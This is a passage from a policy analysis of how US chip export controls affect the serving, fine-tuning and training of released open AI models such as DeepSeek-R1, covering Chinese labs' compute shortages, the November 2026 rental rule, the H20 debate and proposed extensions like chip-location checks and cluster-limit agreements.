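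Sixteen A100s should be enough at Meituan's measured speed. Sixteen RTX PRO 5500s would also be enough, but each user would probably get about 13 tokens per second, compared with 21 at Ant's Pro level.

The H20 servers cost about 400 dollars a day, or 40 cents per employee. Most companies can afford that, but it works out to 13 dollars per million output tokens, more than 20 times the cost at full load, because the servers could handle more than three times the company's peak and hardly anybody uses them at night. A cloud provider can serve other customers during those hours, so a company has little financial reason to run R1 itself unless it needs to keep its data private.

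#### A service with 100 million users

DeepSeek, a real service of roughly this size, had about 129 million monthly users in June 2026, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Suffers Nearly Five-Hour AI Service Outage* (2026). Far fewer people will use it on any one day.

The service in the example would need only about 5 per cent of China's H20s or of Huawei's deployed 910Cs. The 18,000 910Cs required would fill 46 of Huawei's 384-chip machines and draw about 26 megawatts. A100s would probably not be enough, because the service needs more of them than the documented stock. Gaming machines are not a serious option because they would need about 600 million GB of system memory.

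IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* uses a similar calculation for a stronger chip and concludes that DeepSeek could theoretically serve more than 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s. It bases this on estimated token throughput per GPU but doesn't state the model, the speed for each user or how many tokens a user needs.

The IAPS estimate works out at 8,000 users per chip. An H100 generates about 1,130 output tokens per second for requests like Ant's, including the time spent processing prompts. If peak demand is twice the average, each user gets about 6,100 tokens a day, or four answers. An H200 has the same computing speed and more memory bandwidth, so it should do somewhat better. The estimate is therefore reasonable for people who ask a chatbot a few questions a day. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 in China, so DeepSeek probably can't buy that many.

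Heavier use requires many more chips. If each answer takes 10,000 tokens because the model writes a long draft first, 100,000 H100s can serve only about 165 million people who ask five questions a day. The service with 100 million users then needs 194,000 H20s or 68,000 910Cs. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, which uses 2.8 times as many parameters per token as R1, it would need roughly 545,000 H20s, over half of the stock in early 2025.

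Agents multiply a user's token consumption by tens or hundreds, according to Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026). Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash processed 59.2 trillion tokens in one week of November on OpenRouter, a site through which developers use many companies' models. That is three times what the 100 million users in the example would use in a week.

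CnTechPost's *Chinese AI giant DeepSeek recovers from unexpected 12-hour crash* (2026) puts daily token use, apparently for all of China, at more than 100 trillion in March 2026. That is about 35 times the use in the example and would take 1.7 million H20s at the same rates. China's H20s and deployed 910Cs are together equivalent to about 2.1 million H20s. Smaller models and cached prompts reduce the number of chips needed, while training takes up some of the supply. Demand and supply still seem to be of the same order of magnitude, so a shortage is unsurprising.

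### What the shortages at Chinese laboratories show

The clearest evidence of a limit on serving comes from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), which develops the GLM models. In January 2026 it cut new sign-ups for its coding service to 20 per cent of their previous level, according to China Economic Review's *Computing constraints force Z.ai to restrict sign-ups for new AI product*. Wallstreetcn's *Demand is too hot!* (2026) attributes the cut to two serving problems, errors when too many people used the service at once and slow answers at peak times.

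When Zhipu released GLM-5 in February, users had to queue even though the company had repeatedly expanded its clusters of Chinese chips, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* (2026). In April, Zhipu refunded some coding customers.

DeepSeek's outages are weaker evidence. The company had at least ten service incidents in 2026, including one of nearly five hours on 15 October. It did not disclose the cause, but said it had already overhauled the service and removed "single-point dependencies", parts whose failure can stop the whole service. Those changes suggest an engineering fault, though some analysts suspected a lack of computing power, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Offers Compensation After Nearly Five-Hour Outage* (2026). Caixin's *DeepSeek Goes Out for 10 Hours Amid China’s AI Demand Surge* (2026)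 reports that developers' explanations for a long outage in March ranged from a software update to a surge of users.

DeepSeek's limits on free users in November are better evidence. Some people reached their daily quota in less than two hours and received a notice that the servers were busy. These are limits on serving, but training may contribute to them. An industry insider told Yicai Global that DeepSeek may have to divide its chips between training, paying developers and free users.

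DeepSeek had 145 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025, according to CnTechPost, and 129 million in June 2026, so the number of users probably isn't the cause. More tokens per person and more use by developers are likelier explanations.

Moonshot AI has run into both limits. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that the company stopped accepting new Kimi K3 subscribers in July 2026 because demand had nearly reached the capacity of its GPUs. In November, people familiar with the company said that its major releases could come every 12 months or more, instead of every six, if it lost all access to chips abroad, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). That forecast is mainly about training. *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions*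 (OODA Loop) reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips, including the Blackwell generation, and wants more of them for a larger successor.

Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, has about three trillion parameters and missed its planned November release. One of The Business Times' sources partly blames American companies' growing success in stopping distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The new US limits on computing power abroad could add to the delay. Tencent has also postponed its next model, and Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). The chip curbs seem to affect training at Tencent and mainly serving at Alibaba.

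An essay published by the Asia Society argues that building a good model is very different from serving it to the world, and calls for tighter controls. It cites Zhipu's cap and DeepSeek's service problems as signs of strain. The distinction is sound and Zhipu's cap supports it, but DeepSeek's outages are weak evidence because their cause is unknown.

A chip shortage at the developer also limits the use of an open model less than that of a closed one. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights about a week after it paused subscriptions, which would let companies with spare chips offer the model themselves. An expert quoted by Scientific American sees this as a reason for a company with too little hardware to publish its weights, since the model can still spread. The researcher and the company in the example need a copy of the weights, working software and between two and a few dozen chips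 of their own, so they don't depend on Moonshot's chips.

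## What chip controls can still do after a model is released

Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, so chip controls can only affect the hardware people use them on. How much this achieves depends on whether a government wants to stop anyone from running the model, stop harmful fine-tuning, limit the scale of use, or slow work on the next model. The hardware needed for these activities ranges from a single computer to tens of thousands of chips.

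### Four aims

Chip controls cannot stop people from running a released model. A computer with two gaming cards and a terabyte of ordinary DDR5 memory costs $26,500 to $38,000 and runs DeepSeek-R1 as fast as a person reads. Most of the model sits in the DDR5 memory, which every server needs and the chip rules don't cover. Smaller open models run on a laptop.

Harmful fine-tuning is almost as hard to prevent. A LoRA job with 10,000 examples would cost about $26 on rented A100s, or up to $100 in machine time on the gaming computer. Fine-tuning can also weaken or remove a model's built-in safeguards. Controls have more effect on attempts to make a model much more capable, because reinforcement learning on the scale of R1's takes hundreds of data-centre chips for days or weeks.

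A chip shortage limits how many people can use a model at once. A service with 100 million daily users needs about 49,000 H20s or 18,000 Ascend 910Cs, and Zhipu has had to turn customers away. But a shortage affects harmless and harmful uses alike, and a criminal group that needs as much capacity as a company with 1,000 staff can manage with 16 to 24 chips. A shortage that forces a public chatbot to limit free use would hardly affect such a group.

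Chip controls work best at slowing the development of the next model, because pretraining occupies thousands of well-connected chips for months. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Even so, Meituan and China Telecom have pretrained models without Nvidia chips. A chip shortage may also slow a laboratory's public service rather than its research, since the laboratory decides how to divide its chips between them.

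### What 757 H100s can do

The rule of 19 November 2026 sets a limit that can be tested against these aims. A data centre abroad can provide Chinese companies with up to 12,000,000 TPP of advanced chips before the new licence requirement applies:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757 H100s

At the speeds that SGLang's developers measured, an H100 generates about 1,130 output tokens per second for requests like Ant Group's. At full load, 757 of them would generate

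757 × 1,130 × 86,400 seconds = 74 billion output tokens per day

That is enough for 4.8 million people who each ask five questions a day, if peak demand is twice the average. At the median price of $3.92 per chip-hour, renting the chips costs about $71,000 a day.

The table shows how long various training jobs would take:

| Job | Chips used | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA on R1, 10 million tokens | 8 of the 757 | 12 to 31 minutes |
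| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 | 757 | 8 days |
| Pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 | 757 | 5 months |
| A training run of 10^26 operations | 757 | Over 10 years |

The LoRA estimate assumes a tenth to a quarter of peak speed. The next two rows divide DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours by 757, because its H800s do arithmetic as fast as H100s. The last row assumes 40 per cent of peak speed with 16-bit numbers. The data centre could run 94 separate LoRA jobs at once, so the limit does not hinder ordinary fine-tuning. The limit is a serious obstacle to a company that wants to train a model much larger than DeepSeek-V3 at one site.

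For serving, the effect depends on how many sites a company can use. A service with 100 million daily users needs about 16,000 H100s, which would fill 21 data centres, each just below the limit. If the company sends users from a full site to an emptier one, BIS might treat the sites as linked and count them together. The company could instead assign each region to its own site, but it would need more spare chips to handle local peaks.

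An older US rule set a similar limit for H20s. It requires a licence for many chips that the exporter knows will go into a "supercomputer" in China. IFP calculated in April 2025 that a data centre could have about 2,700 H20s without counting as a supercomputer, so the 1.3 million then on order would have had to be split among around 500 data centres to stay under the limit. At Ant Group's speeds, 2,700 H20s running R1 generate 79 billion tokens a day, almost the same number as 757 H100s.

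BIS wants the new rule to keep Chinese companies from using rented chips for "training or running" advanced models. The limit is much better suited to preventing training than to preventing companies from running models.

### The debate over inference chips

The 2025 dispute over the H20 was about whether the United States should restrict chips that are good at running models (inference) but poor at pretraining them. IFP argued that this distinction no longer held because inference chips also help build the next model. Developers use existing models to write training data and to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. IFP added that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so each H20 for China used manufacturing capacity that could have produced an H100 or a B200 for the United States or its allies.

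Somala, writing in ChinaTalk, also called for a ban, and wanted Washington to act before China had bought many more H20s. Controls typically take one to two years to have their full effect, because buyers keep using the chips they already own. The delay is longer for inference, since a chip one generation old may still deliver 60 to 70 per cent of the current generation's performance. Somala conceded that restrictions on the newest chips would not stop China's inference capacity from growing.

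The cases support the claim that inference chips help with development, since 512 H20s could repeat R1's reinforcement learning within three months.

Somala's argument about efficiency is weaker. If China had one-fifteenth as much hardware as the United States but used it 30 times as efficiently, it could run twice as much inference. Somala bases the efficiency figure on R1 costing about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1. But that is also the ratio of the two companies' list prices, which include profit margins. DeepSeek has published its methods, so American companies can use them too.

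#### The case for exporting the H20

In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht sets out the best argument for selling the chip without fully endorsing it. Since 2022, US controls had targeted China's ability to develop frontier models rather than its wider economy. China's strategy relies on using AI in every industry, so Beijing would take a ban on inference chips as a sign that Washington now wanted to hold back Chinese growth. China might respond with sabotage, a state-run AI project, new limits on mineral exports or faster plans for Taiwan. The US government has little reason to provoke such a response if it thinks it is winning.

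Leicht also argues that sales of Nvidia chips delay a Chinese alternative, because companies that can buy them have less reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips.

There are three replies to this case, and Leicht takes them seriously:

- H20s can take over the work of running models, which frees stronger chips in China for training. Leicht answers that a policy of limiting China's total computing power would still look like an attack on its economy.
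- Chinese companies could rent H20s abroad instead of buying them. Leicht doubts that China would accept this, because someone else could switch the chips off at any moment.
- Every H20 sold to China frees a Huawei chip for export, which would help Huawei compete with American suppliers in other countries. Leicht finds this the weightiest objection.

Later events support some of this. The November 2026 rule showed how quickly rented capacity can become unavailable. Two days before it took effect, China's Commerce Ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). That is far milder than the reactions Leicht feared, though by early December the rule was less than three weeks old.

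Leicht also thought China was unlikely to prioritise exports while it was still short of chips. But Huawei began renting out its Ascend 950 abroad in November 2026, when Chinese developers were rationing their services. Huawei evidently wants foreign customers before it can meet demand at home, so H20 sales may affect its exports less than the objection assumes.

#### The case against expanding controls

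In *Export Controls*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, trade lawyer Howell opposes any expansion of the controls. Howell argues that they have pushed China to speed up its efforts to make its own chips, and that governments are poor at directing companies' production. Beijing restricts imports of the H200 because it believes domestic chips better guarantee its security.

Howell also rejects the idea that chips for China displace chips for Americans. The H200 and Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin use different manufacturing processes and packaging, so Nvidia cannot simply switch production from one to the other. This answers part of IFP's argument, which was about H20s, H100s and B200s in 2025. Memory production is less separate, because the same few companies make both generations of high-bandwidth memory. The January 2026 BIS rule also limits displacement directly, by requiring that a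 company's shipments of a product to China and Macau stay below 50 per cent of what it has shipped to US customers.

The claim about self-sufficiency is harder to assess. Controls on finished chips increase demand for Huawei's products, but controls on manufacturing equipment limit how many it can make. IFP argued in 2025 that the 910C could not replace the H20, because it reached only about 60 per cent of the H100's inference performance and Huawei had parts for only about a million chips. Huawei later reported about 90 per cent in its own tests of its 384-chip machine. The performance gap has therefore narrowed considerably, but Huawei's chips are still in short supply.

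Nvidia blamed "outdated" curbs when Chinese companies ordered $35 billion worth of its RTX PRO 5500. The company has a point, since the published limits have not risen with chip speeds and ignore memory bandwidth. But the limits could be updated by tightening or loosening them, and Nvidia has an obvious interest in loosening them.

IFP and Somala seem right that inference chips matter for building models, and Leicht is right that a ban on them also affects ordinary economic use. No rule about the H20 can separate these uses, because the same chip serves both.

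### Four possible extensions

#### Memory bandwidth

BIS restricted the H20 by a letter that binds only Nvidia, whereas a published limit on memory bandwidth would cover every exporter.

IFP suggested two versions. BIS could set a limit in GB per second, or control all data-centre chips packaged with the kinds of high-bandwidth memory it already restricts when sold separately. Either version would cover the H20, but the second would miss the RTX PRO 5500, because Nvidia's workstation cards use GDDR memory instead.

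A numerical limit could cover workstation cards too, but it would have to be low:

| Hardware | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|
| H20 | 4,000 |
| A100 (80 GB) | 2,039 |
| RTX PRO 5500 | about 1,400 |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | about 1,340 |
| Server with 24 DDR5 modules | 1,228 |
| RTX 4090 | about 1,010 |

A memory bandwidth limit of 1,300 GB/s would cover the RTX PRO 5500, but it would also cover a card that Nvidia designed for Chinese gamers. A limit low enough to cover the RTX 4090 would be below the memory bandwidth of an ordinary server. Buyers can also combine several cards, and eight RTX PRO 5500s have almost as much total bandwidth as three H20s. BIS would therefore probably need a second measure alongside the bandwidth limit, just as it uses performance density alongside its limit on arithmetic performance.

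A better measure would still be useful for estimating what a country can do with its chips. Epoch AI has an index that counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. By that index, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A government that counts only arithmetic would miss much of this growth.

#### Gaming and workstation cards

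BIS could lower the TPP limit for cards not marketed for data centres. This would affect the technology companies that have ordered RTX PRO 5500s and smaller buyers such as Weimob. It would not affect the million or more gaming and workstation cards that Chinese companies bought in 2026, or any that are smuggled in.

A TPP limit of 2,400 would heavily burden ordinary buyers because it would cover the RTX 5080 and the RTX 5070 Ti, which people buy mainly for games. Their TPPs are about 3,600 and 2,800 by Nvidia's specifications. Each card has 16 GB of memory, which makes it awkward to use for large models, and it would take 23 of them just to hold R1 at 4 bits.

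A limit on memory size would do less harm to gamers. If BIS required a licence for cards with more than 48 GB, the rule would cover the RTX PRO 5500 but not gaming cards. Engineers, film studios and universities in China would lose access to the largest workstation cards. Nvidia could respond with a 48 GB version, and eight of those would hold R1 at 4 bits with 28 GB to spare. Chinese workshops could also add memory to smaller cards, as they already do with the RTX 4090.

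#### Rented computing

Suppliers have reacted to the November rule more strongly than its text requires. Stan (2026), citing CNBC, reports in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that sellers of Nvidia chips have told specialised AI cloud companies, known as neoclouds, that they will get no chips if they rent any capacity to Chinese firms. Even before the rule, Nvidia had set partners abroad a quota of 51 per cent non-Chinese use, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

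The rule has had further effects, according to *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis analysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they cannot deliver servers already on order, and banks have put loans for related projects on hold. The rule therefore also affects Chinese start-ups that rent a few dozen chips, which its threshold would allow, and local companies that have no Chinese customers.

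The rule covers only exports and transfers to overseas data centres, so it misses Chinese companies that build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Nanos and colleagues say this practice is still legal. Congress or BIS could close the gap, but American cloud companies would then have to check who owns their customers.

A tighter limit on rentals could also cover fine-tuning, but it would be much more burdensome. One server with eight H100s has a TPP of 126,656, about a hundredth of the present limit, and is enough for LoRA on R1. To control such jobs, BIS would have to require identity checks for even very small rentals worldwide. Someone with harmful intentions could still buy a machine instead.

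Restrictions on renting may also increase smuggling. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s went up for sale after the rule, and that a vendor in Shenzhen also sells to Russians and Iranians. A cloud company can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, but the seller of a smuggled chip can't do this after the sale.

#### Chip-location checks

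A location check tests whether a chip is in the country where its owner claims it is. In the version that IFP favours, a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so

maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

A server can check that a chip is nearby by timing its reply. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 315 km from a server in Singapore, can reply in a few milliseconds, while a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, needs at least 17 milliseconds. Software cannot shorten that time, but the check works only if the chip also proves its identity. IFP says the method needs no new hardware in advanced AI chips.

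This would mainly affect smuggling, which Nanos and colleagues believe is extensive. They estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips. China has nearly as many of these chips as H20s, and each is far more powerful than an H20.

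Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of the gap arises because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it was first sent. Some of these servers also contain no AI chips. But servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia are worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary servers. Large-scale smuggling therefore seems very likely, although the total of 1.5 gigawatts relies on SemiAnalysis's private data.

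Location checks would miss Chinese customers who rent chips abroad, since those chips are where they should be. They would also miss Huawei's chips and probably most older ones. The direct burden on honest buyers would be small, mainly having to connect the chip to a server from time to time. The political problems could be larger, because Chinese regulators have already alleged that the H20 contains a backdoor, and a feature that reports a chip's location would add to their suspicions.

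IFP would make the feature voluntary, but chips without it would face stricter licensing in countries where smuggling is common, giving Nvidia a commercial reason to include it. This seems the most worthwhile of the four extensions, because it enforces existing limits without taking any product away from legal buyers.

### Agreements that limit clusters

An international agreement could control clusters directly, including those with Chinese chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. Their draft would prohibit clusters above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars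 in 2025.

The draft would also ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Existing models could stay in use. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and five years to reach 10^24. A secret cluster below the limit could therefore do some training that needs approval, but it would make very slow progress towards a frontier model.

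If an H100-equivalent is a matter of peak arithmetic, the hardware in the cases compares with the limit of 16 as follows:

| Hardware | Use | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 RTX 5090s with system memory | R1 for one person | 0.8 |
| 8 H20s | R1 for one person | 1.2 |
| 24 H20s | R1 for 1,000 staff | 3.6 |
| 24 Ascend 910Cs | R1 for 1,000 staff | 18 |
| 112 H20s | Full-parameter training of R1 | 17 |
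| 84 Ascend 910Cs | Full-parameter training of R1 | 64 |
| 384 Ascend 910Cs | One CloudMatrix384 | 291 |
| 49,000 H20s | R1 for 100 million daily users | 7,300 |

The limit would not affect individuals or most companies, but it would require every large service to run in a monitored facility. It would also repeat a weakness of the US rules, because arithmetic performance understates what an H20 can do. An organisation could keep 106 H20s without monitoring. That is enough for three of Ant's 32-chip units, which together handle 1,536 conversations at once and could serve a company with about 18,000 staff.

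The agreement's training thresholds would separate small adaptations from major improvements. Fine-tuning all of R1's parameters on 10 million tokens takes 2.2 × 10^18 operations, less than a four-thousandth of the 10^22 that would require monitoring. R1's reinforcement learning probably exceeded that threshold, even if it used the chips only a tenth as efficiently as V3's pretraining. The agreement could therefore greatly limit attempts to turn an open model into a more capable one, though it would do little to prevent ordinary harmful fine-tuning.

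Verification would be difficult. Scher and colleagues propose combining production records, intelligence, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers, an approach that relies on AI chips being expensive and specialised. Gaming cards are much less so than H100s, which are both, and 38 RTX 5090s are enough to exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they expect monitoring to become harder as hardware spreads.

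### How soon one gaming card catches up

Small models keep improving, so a given ability requires less and less hardware. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single top gaming card, such as the RTX 5090, could run models that performed as well as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The RTX 5090 cost under $2,500 at the time.

Epoch AI's data includes, for example, OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and it scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. In July 2025, the Alibaba model scored 53. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up about 15 GB, less than half of an RTX 5090's memory.

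Epoch AI notes that the real delay is probably longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. The data end in August 2025, so they do not show whether small models have kept up with the far more capable agents of 2026. The price of the card has also risen sharply since then. Still, if the delay is anywhere near a year, controls on large chips can keep an ability away from individuals only for a limited time. They can limit how many copies run at once for much longer.

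### Other levers

Once a model's weights are published, no one can keep its dangerous abilities from spreading. Somala proposes a test for American developers that compares the lead the United States would give up with how well each country could use the model. This test covers competition between states. A government worried about crime or terrorism would also have to ask what the model adds to the open models already available. Washington can influence American developers, but the strongest open models are Chinese, so any limit on their release depends on Beijing and the companies that develop them.

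Governments can also act through hosting services, which most users will prefer because they cost far less per token than a gaming machine and can run models too large for almost any home computer. A host can check its customers, refuse harmful requests and block accounts. The January 2026 rule already requires Chinese buyers of licensed chips to screen customers and prevent unauthorised remote access, and BIS could add conditions about misuse. Checks by hosts would catch careless or poorly funded users, but not someone willing to buy a machine.

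Defences against misuse work wherever the model runs. Software companies can repair flaws before attackers find them, DNA synthesis labs can screen orders, and banks can improve their fraud checks. These measures take time, and the best open models are only three to four months behind the best public closed ones. When a developer finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, defenders should therefore assume that anyone with a suitable server will be able to use it in a few months, and anyone with a single gaming card in perhaps a year or so.
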